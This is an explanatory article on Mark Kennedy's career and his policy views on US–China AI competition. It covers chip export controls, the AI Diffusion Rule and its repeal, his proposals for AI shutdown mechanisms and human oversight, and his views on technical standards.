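# Mark Kennedy on AI and US–China technology competition

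## Who Mark Kennedy is and how he came to the China question

Mark Kennedy (born 1957) is an American former congressman, business executive and university president who writes on how the United States should compete with China in artificial intelligence. A Republican, he represented Minnesota in the House of Representatives from 2001 to 2007. New York University's Development Research Institute, which studies economic development, now lists him as its director. In that role he runs the Wahba Initiative for Strategic Competition, a policy program on economic and technological competition between great powers.

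Kennedy argues that the United States has an edge over China in AI but could lose it, and that keeping advanced chips from China's military will not be enough to preserve it. He wants the country to sell American AI to as many other nations as it safely can, write the technical rules with its allies, and avoid regulation heavy enough to slow its own companies.

Several terms recur in his writing and the debate around it. Compute means the chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI models. Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of certain technology abroad or require a license for it. The AI stack is the set of layers an AI service needs, from power, networks and chips to cloud services, models and applications. Technical standards are agreed specifications that let products from different makers work together and meet set requirements. An open-weight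 model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds.

### From the Wilson Center to New York University

Kennedy became director of the Wahba Institute for Strategic Competition at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, in 2023. He no longer holds that job, and the Wilson Center calls him the institute's former director on its biographical page, *Mark Kennedy*. Many web pages still list him as director, including a contact page on his website and the profile *Mark Kennedy* from the Boston Global Forum, a policy group he works with.

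His move came after the Trump administration cut back the Wilson Center. On March 15, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling several federally chartered bodies, including the center, to cut their staff and functions to the minimum the law requires. Elon Musk's government efficiency task force turned to the center soon afterward. About 130 employees lost access to their email and went on leave, and the center's president, Mark Green, resigned on April 1. The center still exists under new leadership. Like Kennedy's program, the Kennan Institute, the center's oldest and largest part, continued elsewhere, declaring itself an independent nonprofit in November 2025.

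On September 24, 2025, the NYU Development Research Institute (2025) announced the Wahba initiative and said that Kennedy would join as a senior fellow to lead it. Three professors, Rajeev Dehejia, Jonathan Morduch and Yaw Nyarko, directed the institute at the time. Kennedy has since become the institute's director.

### Business, Congress and two universities

Kennedy came to politics from corporate finance and retail. He started as a certified public accountant and later worked at the food company Pillsbury, where he helped buy Häagen-Dazs and expand the ice cream brand abroad. According to his website, he was treasurer during the merger and reorganization that created today's Macy's. In 2000, in his first run for any office, he beat a four-term Democrat by 155 votes.

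In the House he was a free trader. He voted for the Central America Free Trade Agreement and for fast-track authority, which lets a president submit a trade deal to Congress for a vote without amendments. In those years he also met one-on-one with China's foreign minister and Taiwan's president, according to his website. He gave up his seat in 2006 to run for the Senate and lost to Amy Klobuchar. The next year he joined the president's Advisory Committee for Trade Policy and Negotiations, a panel of outside advisers to the US trade representative. He advised George W. Bush and Barack Obama on trade, according to an Associated Press story carried by CBS News, *Former MN Congressman Tapped As UND President*.

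That story covered his appointment to the University of North Dakota, which he led until 2019, having started in 2016, before becoming president of the University of Colorado system. *Ex-MN congressman's voting record clouds bid for university job* (MPR News, 2019) described how his record in Congress complicated his candidacy in Colorado. The regents chose him by five votes to four on party lines. He left in 2021, after Democrats had won control of the board and the Boulder campus's faculty assembly had censured him over diversity and inclusion. His university years show in his later work, which treats research funding and the supply of scientists as instruments of national competition. Since 2021 he has also been an Air Force civic leader, a private citizen appointed to support the Secretary of the Air Force, and he is a senior fellow at the Center for Naval Analyses, a defense research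 organization. He trained in accounting and business, and he writes about AI in terms of markets, alliances and government policy, relying on others for the engineering.

### The 2001 vote on trade with China

Kennedy traces his current views to a vote he cast in his first year in Congress on whether China should keep "normal trade relations", the tariff treatment the United States gives almost every country. Under the Trade Act of 1974, China had this status only through a presidential waiver that had to be renewed each year, and Congress could block the renewal with a joint resolution.

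By 2001 this procedure was nearly obsolete. In 2000, before Kennedy arrived, Congress had passed a law making China's status permanent, but only once China joined the World Trade Organization. China had not yet joined, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Voting on NTR for China Again in 2001, and Past Congressional Decisions*, so President Bush had to recommend one more yearly extension. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, introduced a resolution to block the extension.

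The House rejected Rohrabacher's resolution on July 19, 2001, by 259 votes to 169. Like most of his party, Kennedy voted no, which was a vote to preserve China's trade status (Congressional Record, 2001). Republicans opposed the resolution 157 to 62, while Democrats split almost evenly, 105 for and 102 against (ProPublica, *House Vote 255*).

The result mattered little because the important decision had come the year before. Sander Levin, a Michigan Democrat who led part of the opposition to the resolution, told the House that blocking the extension would suspend China's status for a few months, until the country joined the World Trade Organization and regained it. Kennedy's vote is good evidence of what he believed in 2001, but it did little to bring about the trade relationship he later regretted.

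More than two decades later, in the policy paper *Ten Steps to Win the AI Race*, Kennedy (2024) recalled sharing a common view that democracy and capitalism were advancing and that digital technology would help spread both. He had expected the internet to let citizens hold their governments to account, and had hoped that trade and contact would draw China into the rules-based international order. It had seemed "inconceivable" to him that innovation could flourish in a country that restricted information. In a one-word paragraph, "Oops," he acknowledged that he had been wrong.

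He wrote this recollection after the outcome was known, but it fits what his colleagues were saying in the chamber. Ron Kind, a Wisconsin Democrat, said he had asked five Chinese university students what excited them most, and almost all of them answered "the Internet". Ric Keller, a Florida Republican, said that the television pictures of students facing tanks had given way to pictures of students outside internet cafes. Some supporters of trade were more guarded. Levin warned that trade would not be a panacea, and he wanted pressure on China alongside engagement.

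Kennedy draws three lessons from the failure of those hopes:

- Technology has in many cases undermined democracy and strengthened authoritarian governments.
- China is intent on subverting the rules-based order.
- Closed societies can advance technology.

Opponents of normal trade relations had warned of much of this before Kennedy voted. An article entered into the Congressional Record during the debate described how Beijing blocked foreign news sites, monitored e-mail and arrested people who evaded its controls. Its author concluded that "nations shape the uses of technology rather than the other way around". Rohrabacher argued that China was spending its trade surplus with the United States, then about $80 billion a year, on modernizing its military and expanding its nuclear forces. The evidence for at least the first of Kennedy's lessons was available in 2001, but he and most of the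 House gave more weight to the hope that China would change.

Kennedy's claim that closed societies can advance technology matters most for his argument about AI, because if censorship stifled invention, the United States could expect to stay ahead without a strategy. His main example is a hypersonic missile that China tested in August 2021, which circled the globe and then maneuvered toward its target. He writes that its guidance system "likely" used AI and that American technology enabled the weapon in significant part, so the test is better evidence for restricting what American companies sell to China than for China's ability to innovate alone. His other example, the Chinese company Huawei, has a similar weakness. He credits Huawei with overcoming US sanctions and winning smartphone customers from Apple with a new chip of its own, but he also notes that technology from TSMC, the Taiwanese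 chipmaker, had turned up in recent Huawei chips.

Kennedy remains in favor of trade in general. In the same paper he writes that continued trade between the two countries helps deter aggression, and he accepts that splitting technology markets is costly, though he puts security first. He also argues that worldwide sales pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead. He gave up the belief that commerce would change China's political system, but he still believes, as free traders do, in the value of large foreign markets. He therefore wants tight limits on chips for China but as few limits as possible on sales to everyone else.

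### The Wahba institute and the Wahba initiative

After Colorado, Kennedy became a fellow at the Wilson Center and then director of its new Wahba institute. In its founding announcement, the Wilson Center described the institute's aim as shaping conversations and proposing policy reforms to strengthen American leadership. The institute was funded by the foundation of Sadek Wahba, an economist who chairs the infrastructure investment firm I Squared Capital. Wahba also chaired the institute's steering committee and later paid for the New York University program. Infrastructure is both his business and one of the program's main subjects, which is relevant when reading its work on how to finance ports, grids and data networks.

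The Wahba institute published papers and held events, and AI was only part of its work. Kennedy wrote with Lea Thome about what they called China's "global web of digital control", and with Christa Brzozowski about China's gains at sea. In other papers, labeled "360° View", several authors addressed a single question, such as how Southeast Asia could attract foreign investment in chips and AI, or what a US sovereign wealth fund should look like.

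Its events gave Kennedy access to people in office. On January 22, 2025, two days after President Trump's second inauguration, he moderated a discussion of what the new administration would mean for competition with China and other powers. The keynote speaker was Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Moolenaar said that the party treats the United States as "an enemy to be harmed", according to the committee's *Moolenaar Delivers Remarks on Strategic Competition with China Under the Trump Administration* (2025). Kennedy is less harsh in *Ten Steps*, where he still sees a use for trade with China. The event was part of a joint project of the Wilson Center and the Boston Global Forum, according to the forum's *Strategic Competition in the Second Trump Administration* (2025). Kennedy sits on the forum's Board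 of Thinkers, and the forum co-sponsored *Ten Steps*.

At New York University, Kennedy's work has moved closer to the concerns of poorer countries. In *Strategic Competition at NYU*, an essay published the day after the launch, Kennedy (2025) organized the Wahba initiative around infrastructure, supply chains, digital technology and alliances. Under digital technology, he asks how democracies can keep control of their AI, cloud and telecom systems without breaking up the global internet. He argues that nations will side with whoever brings them electricity, broadband, jobs and education, and he calls development "the front line" of the competition. According to a note at the end, he developed the essay with the help of AI tools, and the arguments and conclusions are his own.

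The initiative publishes short policy briefs, organizes panels and holds private roundtables. A roundtable in Washington on June 4, 2026, followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The NYU Development Research Institute published a summary that attributes no comment to any person or organization. The summary is useful for seeing which ideas are in circulation, but it is weak evidence of Kennedy's own position because readers cannot tell which points were his. The briefs also need some care, because Kennedy did not write all of them. David Yu, an affiliate of the initiative, wrote the one arguing that financing contracts, as well as access to chips, determine who can build AI capacity.

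### Testimony and written advice

Kennedy submitted AI proposals to the White House science office in March 2025, and the Wahba initiative later sent the Commerce Department comments on its program for exporting American AI. Both were responding to requests for public input, which anyone may answer, so the documents show what he proposed but not that officials took his advice.

Web searches turn up no record of Kennedy testifying before a committee of Congress on AI or China. They do not establish whether he has testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and holds its own hearings. He has testified to state legislators, but on a different subject. As president of the University of North Dakota, he made the university's case to a state House appropriations panel, as the university's *‘Swimming’ into a New Economy* describes.

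## November 2024 to May 2025: ten steps and the dispute over chip export quotas

Kennedy presented his program for AI competition at Harvard University on November 25, 2024, according to *Mark Kennedy Speaks at “AIWS – New Democracy” Conference* (Boston Global Forum, 2025). The paper version, *Ten Steps to Win the AI Race*, came out on December 4. Less than six weeks later, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and capped exports of AI chips to the middle tier. Kennedy had urged the US government to sell AI to as many countries as security allowed, and he attacked the caps within two weeks of the rule.

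### The ten steps

In the paper, Kennedy calls on the United States to:

1. Build public trust in AI, partly through balanced regulation.
2. Invest in research, talent, computing and data.
3. Stop aiding China's military with American technology.
4. Prevent foreign powers from manipulating connected devices or public opinion.
5. End dependence on China in technology supply chains.
6. Sell to as many nations as possible.
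7. Contest access to data.
8. Lead the writing of AI standards.
9. Work with allies on restrictions and on research.
10. Stay ahead in military uses of AI.

Kennedy's argument rests mostly on denying chips to China's military, investing at home and selling abroad, which are financially linked. He starts with the export controls of October 2022, which restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Washington expanded those controls in 2023 and 2024. He supports them on security grounds but thinks their effect is limited. They push China to build up its own chip industry, and they cost Western makers of chip equipment revenue as those companies leave the Chinese market. They also fail if allies with similar technology keep selling, so Washington worked with Japan and the Netherlands on them.

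Kennedy argues that the United States therefore has to invent faster than China can catch up. He complains that Congress never appropriated all the research money it had authorized in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and he notes that China produces twice as many doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. He wants the United States to increase public research funding, expand science education and welcome foreign talent. He argues that sales abroad also speed up invention by funding companies' own research, and he warns that the PRC "will happily add any customer the US excludes."

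The Gulf states are a difficult case for chip exports. They offer AI companies large subsidies and cheap energy, and Saudi Arabia has committed $100 billion to AI. They also have close business and academic ties to China, and some have poor human rights records. Kennedy advises weighing such sales carefully and monitoring them, but he doesn't say how much risk is too much. He also notes that Chinese users could still reach restricted chips through cloud services, and he proposes no remedy. The AI Diffusion Rule tried to settle both issues with quotas and conditions.

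### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, issued the rule on January 13, 2025. Earlier controls had required licenses for advanced AI chips going to China and certain other groups of countries. The new rule, whose text appears in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), extended the requirement worldwide and set different terms for each tier.

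The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based in these countries could buy chips for use there without a license if they certified that they would not pass them on to buyers elsewhere. The bottom tier consisted of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under US arms embargoes, and BIS would deny their license applications by default. The middle tier contained all other countries. Kennedy counts more than 140 of these and calls them intermediate countries.

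Each intermediate country had a quota for 2025 through 2027 of 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the combined computing power of its chips. This was equivalent to 50,000 advanced chips, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). BIS would normally approve licenses until a country reached its quota and refuse them afterward. A government that signed a technology security agreement with Washington could double its quota to 100,000 chips. A buyer could also import up to about 1,700 chips a year without a license, and these did not count toward the quota.

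Data center companies could avoid the country quotas by becoming approved operators, or "validated end users," if they met strict security conditions. For example, server areas could not have windows, and operators had to end their dependence on Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment. A company based in the top tier could apply for universal status, which let it build anywhere outside the bottom tier. Companies based in intermediate countries could apply for national status, one country at a time, with an allowance that rose to about 320,000 chips per country by 2027. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips sent to approved operators did not count toward the host country's quota.

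Operators with universal status had to accept limits on where they put their chips:

- An American operator had to keep at least 50 percent of its AI computing power in the United States.
- Any operator, American or not, could place at most 25 percent in intermediate countries.
- Any operator could place at most 7 percent in a single intermediate country.

An American cloud company with universal status and 100,000 identical chips must keep at least 50,000 of them in the United States. It may send up to 25,000 to intermediate countries, but no more than 7,000 to any one of them, so it needs at least four such countries to use the full allowance. The other 25,000 can go to top-tier countries or stay in the United States. A French company with the same number of chips has the same limits for intermediate countries. It doesn't have to keep any chips in the United States, but must keep at least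 75,000 in top-tier countries.

These limits rose with the size of the company. An operator with a million chips could put 70,000 in one intermediate country, more than that country's basic quota, and several operators could do so at once. The quota limited what ordinary buyers could import, but approved operators, most of them American, could run much larger data centers.

The rule also required licenses to export the trained parameters, or weights, of the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish their weights. It exempted open-weight models.

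### Kennedy's case against the quotas

Kennedy (2025) published *America's AI Strategy* on January 24, 2025, four days after President Trump took office. He accused Washington of "playing defense while China plays to win" and offered suggestions for the AI action plan that the new administration was about to write.

He wanted to keep much of the rule. He endorsed worldwide licensing, the restrictions on approved operators and the controls on closed model weights because they made it harder for China to benefit from American compute. He would have dropped the country quotas and the placement limits, perhaps replacing them with reports that would help officials decide on license applications. He also wanted intermediate countries to be able to earn top-tier treatment, which the rule did not allow, though it offered their governments a larger quota.

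Some of his objections were practical. India and Tuvalu received the same basic quota. When a country's quota ran short, officials would have to choose between competing companies without a live count of the world's compute. Kennedy shared the aim of keeping data centers in the United States, but thought cheap energy, faster permits and skilled workers would do more for it than a 50 percent requirement.

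His larger objection was that quotas and paperwork would discourage American companies from pursuing business in intermediate countries. Those countries would still want data centers on their own soil and would turn to Chinese suppliers, which sell subsidized packages through the Digital Silk Road, China's program to build digital systems abroad. Each lost sale would take research money from an American company and give it to a Chinese competitor. In time, he argued, the United States would lose its technical lead, and China would control data centers and networks across much of the world.

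This chain of events depends on American chipmakers having chips to spare and China having enough good chips to export, and Kennedy does not establish either condition. The first matters because a company that can sell its whole output elsewhere loses little when a quota blocks one buyer. On the second, Kennedy concedes that China will need time to match American high-end compute, though he expects its companies to compete in the meantime with cheaper and more efficient AI. He does not estimate how many sales American companies would have lost because of the quotas.

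### Checking his account of the rule

Kennedy wrote that the top tier left out 22 members of NATO. It left out 19, because the rule's list included 13 of the alliance's 32 members, counting the United States. Poland and Greece, the two he named, were among those left out. He was right that the tier excluded 17 European Union countries.

He also described the 25 percent limit as a limit on non-American operators, but it applied to American ones too. He was right that the placement limits would constrain a French company that wanted to build in neighboring EU countries. But the company could still serve customers there from data centers in France, unless they wanted to train the most advanced closed models.

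In his Harvard speech *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World* on April 22, 2025, Kennedy (2025) said that US export controls "currently" gave only 18 countries unrestricted access to chips, and he repeated the figure of 22 NATO allies. The rule had taken legal effect in January, but companies did not have to comply until May 15, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). The limits Kennedy described were therefore not yet binding when he spoke, and exporters could still sell under the older, narrower license requirements.

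### The argument for broad controls

The Biden administration defended the rule as a way to thwart smuggling and close loopholes in the earlier controls. A buyer in a third country can ship chips on to China, and an official who reviews one order at a time may not notice. A national quota limits how much can leak even when that review fails. A smuggler could still get around the rule by setting up many small buyers and ordering up to 1,700 chips for each, so exporters had to notify BIS of small-order shipments above roughly 200 chips.

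Remote access is harder to police because a Chinese company can rent time on chips in, say, Malaysia without moving any across a border. Kennedy agreed this was a problem and supported the rule's restrictions on approved operators, so he differed from the rule's defenders mainly over whether licensing and reporting would be enough without quotas.

Supporters could also point to BIS's argument that a three-year schedule would make its policy predictable for industry. Without one, Washington might have to negotiate with each country over access to compute, an option listed in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Each government would then have reason to hold out for better terms than its neighbors received, and companies could not plan until the talks ended. Kennedy's path to trusted status would have raised some of the same difficulty, since someone would have had to decide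 which countries had earned it.

### From the May 2025 announcement to the rules of late 2026

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS announced on May 13, 2025, that it would rescind the rule, stop enforcing it at once and write a replacement later. Companies would have had to start complying 48 hours later, Kharon noted. BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, the main Chinese alternative to American chips, could violate US export controls.

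The AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect after the announcement, Pillsbury (2026) advised its clients, although nobody was enforcing it. BIS sent a replacement rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the non-enforcement order was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress.

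US policy on chip sales to China changed several times. The Trump administration halted exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with US limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips with case-by-case review. Exporters must certify, among other things, that enough chips remain available in the United States (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The new policy is looser than the policy of denial Kennedy supported in *Ten Steps*.

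Few of these chips seem to have arrived by the summer. BIS approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records label them "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

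BIS finally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in a new rule aimed mainly at remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes its two main controls on AI chips:

- Exporters need a license to supply a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it provides significant compute to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 chips of the kind the White House used to describe the 2025 quotas. Data centers already above it have 90 days to obtain a license.
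- Exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Sales to American companies operating there are exempt, but the exporter must report them.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that those five countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The outcome matches Kennedy's advice on quotas and placement limits but drops several controls he wanted to keep. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, lists the deletions.

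| Part of the AI Diffusion Rule | Kennedy's advice, January 2025 | US rules since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Country quotas | Drop | Gone |
| Limits on where operators place chips | Drop, perhaps require reports | Gone |
| Worldwide licensing of AI chips | Keep | Gone; licenses required for listed countries and for data centers serving Chinese companies |
| Approved data center operators | Keep, with restrictions | Gone |
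| Controls on closed model weights | Keep | Gone |
| Three tiers of countries | Keep, with a path into the top tier | Gone |

### Which of his forecasts can now be judged

Kennedy predicted that American dominance would erode if the government left the rule unchanged. The quotas never took effect, so this prediction was never tested. His warning about allies has more evidence behind it. Polish and Israeli officials objected within days, and Morrison Foerster says the May 2025 announcement came amid protests from partners, allies and industry.

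He also believed that the United States could hold back China's AI without quotas. The 18 months after May 2025 offer only a partial test, because Washington stopped enforcing both the quotas he opposed and the worldwide licensing he wanted to keep. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis says its data show that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is one firm's figure, reported secondhand, but the government's decision to require licenses for sales to five more countries also suggests serious leakage. The defenders of broad controls were right about the danger of leakage, but it is unknown whether Kennedy's mix of licensing and reporting would have contained it.

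So far, lost sales don't seem to have left chipmakers with much less money for research. Nvidia took in about $216 billion in fiscal 2026, according to Gayed, after more than three years of controls on its sales to China. Cloud companies may be more exposed. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or canceled since the November rule, though some of it is presumably the Chinese rental business that the rule aims to stop.

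A closer test of Kennedy's argument has just begun in Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. They are among the five countries that now face license requirements, and all three were on his January 2025 list of nations that heavy restrictions could push toward China. If their companies buy Chinese systems in large numbers, that would support his view that excluded customers turn to China.

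## March 2025: his proposals on AI regulation, safety and technical standards

On March 15, 2025, two months after he attacked the chip export quotas, Kennedy sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy his ideas for the government's coming AI Action Plan. Kennedy's *A Strategic Vision for US AI Leadership* (2025) calls for a few binding controls on dangerous AI systems and leaves most other risks to voluntary action by companies. A note in the version he filed, Boston Global Forum's *A Strategic Vision for US AI Leadership* (2025), states that the views are his own, not the Wilson Center's.

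### Binding controls on dangerous systems

Kennedy wants developers to build in mechanisms that can switch an AI system off immediately if it departs from its intended function or creates a security risk. He considers this most important for autonomous weapons, financial trading, infrastructure control and medical diagnosis. He also wants the government to be able to suspend a system that poses serious safety or security risks until its maker corrects it. This would be a last resort if the industry's own safeguards failed.

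Kennedy compares the suspension power to vehicle recalls by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. But carmakers must meet federal safety standards and report defects, so the agency has rules and information to use before it orders a recall. Kennedy wants AI safety standards to be voluntary and does not propose mandatory reporting of failures, so officials would have little basis for deciding whether to suspend an AI system.

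Some of the missing information could come from the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Kennedy wanted the institute to lead independent risk assessments of high-risk models. He did not say whether developers would have to submit their models for testing. At the time, they did so under voluntary agreements.

Open-weight models are harder to shut down or suspend because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded, and a user who controls the software can remove a shutdown mechanism. Kennedy recognizes that people can retrain these models for harmful purposes, and he asks for safeguards against misuse. He doesn't explain how a shutdown or suspension would work for them, though an order could still bind a hospital or bank that used such a model.

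Shutting a system down can also do harm, for example if it runs a power grid. *Engineering Trust in a Divided Digital World* (Kennedy, November 2025) called for networks that "fail-operate rather than fail-safe", meaning that they keep working when something breaks. That is compatible with Kennedy's shutdown requirement only if operators can turn off the AI and run the grid another way. The essay does recommend a fallback for every critical system.

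Kennedy also asks for public investment in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and in interpretability, the study of how models produce their outputs. He cites ROOST, which offers free, open-source safety tools, as an example of useful safety work. These mainly help online platforms find harmful content, which is a different problem from controlling an advanced AI system.

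He proposes that the United States explore agreements with China and Russia to prevent the misuse of AI in nuclear command and control. He cites a November 2024 report that Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. He adds that agreements should not limit American advances in military AI, which leaves room only for narrow promises about particular uses. He does not discuss how any party would verify compliance.

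### How much a human should decide

Kennedy matches the degree of human involvement to the risk.

| Kind of oversight | What the human does | Kennedy's examples |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Makes the decision | Autonomous weapons, medical AI |
| On the loop | Can intervene while the AI runs mostly by itself | Self-driving cars, AI-assisted financial systems |
| Over the loop | Provides "necessary input or oversight" | National security and research models |
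| Human-guided AI | Supervises very little | Low-risk settings |

"Over the loop" is too vague to use as a rule, because the definition would also cover both of the rows above it.

His treatment of weapons is less strict than the table suggests. Later in the submission he writes that, as warfare becomes more automated, "human in the loop" will increasingly mean building human judgment into a system's design, without a person intervening in every decision. Under that reading, a weapon could choose and attack a target without human approval, as long as people had set its rules beforehand. Yet he also gives autonomous weapons as an example of AI that needs "direct human decision-making".

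### What he leaves to companies

Kennedy prefers voluntary measures for most of AI's effects on society. On bias, he supports industry-led work and opposes "costly and restrictive government audits." Companies would develop their own privacy protections, and the government would work with them on voluntary safeguards for children. Labels on AI-generated content and protections against deepfakes would also be voluntary, because he worries that rules against disinformation could restrict political speech.

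This division largely follows the ranking he gave in a speech in Paris on February 11, 2025 (Wilson Center, 2025). He put human control of AI first, then the victory of the democratic model over China's, then social concerns such as bias, privacy and children's welfare. He argued that countries could deal with the social concerns effectively only if they succeeded at the first two priorities, and that excessive regulation could hand the lead to China.

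The line is hard to apply when one product raises both kinds of concern. If a chatbot encouraged children to hurt themselves, Kennedy's proposals on children would leave the safeguards to the company, but the suspension power he proposes would let officials withdraw it as a serious safety risk. Similarly, a diagnostic tool might miss a disease more often in women than in men. Kennedy wants a mandatory off switch for medical AI but leaves bias to industry, and the tool may be working as its maker designed it.

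He could resolve such cases by setting a threshold, such as the number of people at risk or the severity of the injury, above which binding measures replace voluntary ones, but he gives examples instead. He also asks for voluntary safety frameworks "without heavy-handed government mandates" in the same document that calls for mandatory shutdown mechanisms. The two requests are consistent if the mandates cover only emergencies, but he never says that they do.

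His reliance on companies also fits poorly with his concern about public trust. He cites a survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which American trust in AI companies fell from 50 to 35 percent in five years, and warns that this could weaken US leadership. Yet he asks those companies to lead on privacy, bias and child safety, without giving evidence that voluntary measures would restore that trust.

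In *Ten Steps*, from December 2024, Kennedy wrote that America "should implement balanced regulations" that encourage innovation while addressing the risks of bias and misinformation. By March 2025 he wanted voluntary measures for both. He also moved toward firmer rules on safety, proposing mandatory shutdown mechanisms and a suspension power, neither of which was in *Ten Steps*. Kennedy doesn't explain either change in the submission.

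He returned to the labeling of AI content in September 2025. *Who Writes the Digital Rules, Wins the Future* (Kennedy and Rockwell, 2025) called for an agreement among democracies that would include standards for showing where AI-generated content comes from. Such an agreement would go further than a request to individual companies, though governments could agree on a labeling format without requiring anyone to use it.

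### Why technical standards matter to him

Companies increasingly build AI services from parts that others supply, such as data, models and applications. Yoo argues in an essay on AI standards that standards define how those parts connect and clarify who is responsible for what. Standards can also open markets. Panelists in Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* compared security standards for AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, to the encryption standards that made online shopping possible. A company whose design becomes the standard has compatible products ready before its competitors do and may collect patent fees from them.

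Kennedy puts more weight on the political effects. He argues in *Ten Steps* that global standards will support AI systems that either empower citizens or control them, and that China has long tried to influence bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. He wants Washington to work with companies and allies so that these bodies adopt standards in line with American values.

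Kennedy gives little evidence about China's role, but others have provided some. The Wall Street Journal op-ed *If the U.S. Doesn't Set Global Tech Standards, China Will* (2025) recounts that at a UN telecom forum in 2019, Chinese engineers proposed replacing the internet's basic design with New IP, which the op-ed describes as a government-controlled system built for surveillance and censorship. By 2021, China held more than 30 percent of the leadership positions in the technical committees of the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and the United States held less than 8 percent. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs an ITU study group on cybersecurity, credits China with planning and organizing its standards work and says Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, according to Tech Policy Press's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*.

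The figures support Kennedy's claim that China is very active, but they don't show that it usually gets its way. Leadership positions are an imperfect measure of influence. China shelved New IP after Western governments opposed it. In 2022 the ITU's members elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, as secretary-general. *How China became the standard maker* (Lott, 2022) describes that election as a fight over control of the internet. The ITU is also only one of many standards bodies, and *A New “Great Game?”* (CIRA, 2022) predicted that Chinese influence would vary between bodies and working groups.

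### The case against a larger government role

Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) warned in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* that the United States might overreact to China's activities and undermine the standards system. US restrictions on exports to Huawei in 2019 had already weakened American participation in standards bodies where Washington wanted more influence. Some American companies held back in meetings that Huawei attended because they feared that sharing technical information would break the law, and BIS had to issue a rule in 2020 to reassure them.

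Industry-led bodies also have a good record. Digital Watch's *Internet Standards and Frontier Technologies* (2026) summarizes a May 2026 session at which Peter Thomassen argued that the main internet standards organizations generally work well and coordinate effectively. He saw the difficulty as the complexity of many of the resulting technologies, which keeps them from being widely adopted without further support. If he is right, more government pressure inside the meetings would do little good and could encourage other governments to do the same.

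This objection applies to some of Kennedy's proposals more than others. In March 2025 he asked for "transparent, market-driven AI standards", which fits an industry-led system. Helping more American engineers attend meetings, as the Wall Street Journal op-ed recommends, would fit it too. However, *AI Governance & Leadership*, on Kennedy's website, proposes writing AI governance requirements into trade agreements, infrastructure investments and development financing. A country might then adopt an American-backed standard to get a loan, whatever the standard's technical merits. This is much closer to the interference critics fear.

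### European rules and interoperability

Kennedy's other worry about standards concerns Europe. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans practices such as social scoring and sets strict obligations for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. In Paris he called the EU's framework "onerous" and said it had already delayed AI features from major technology companies and burdened small businesses. In August, Kennedy (2025) wrote in *Outrunning the Dragon Means Running Together* that the AI Act had contributed to an exodus of top technology talent.

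The evidence for these effects is thin. When Apple held back AI features in Europe in 2024, it blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Kennedy gives no figures for the loss of talent. The AI Act was too new to explain much of it, because when he wrote, its bans had applied for about six months and its rules for general-purpose models for less than two weeks.

Wooster (2026) shares his broader concern, arguing in *Washington Is Ceding the Digital World to Brussels and Beijing* that the EU is trying to rewrite the rules of the digital economy at America's expense. He cites a 2023 deal in Kenya that bundled European money for broadband and digital skills. But the contrast between a Europe that regulates and an America that innovates may be too simple. Charumbira (2026) reports in *How Wide is the Atlantic* that the scholars Joseph Dunne and Andreas Jungherr disputed it at a 2026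 event, where Dunne observed that both sides had built their AI policies on the same three concerns.

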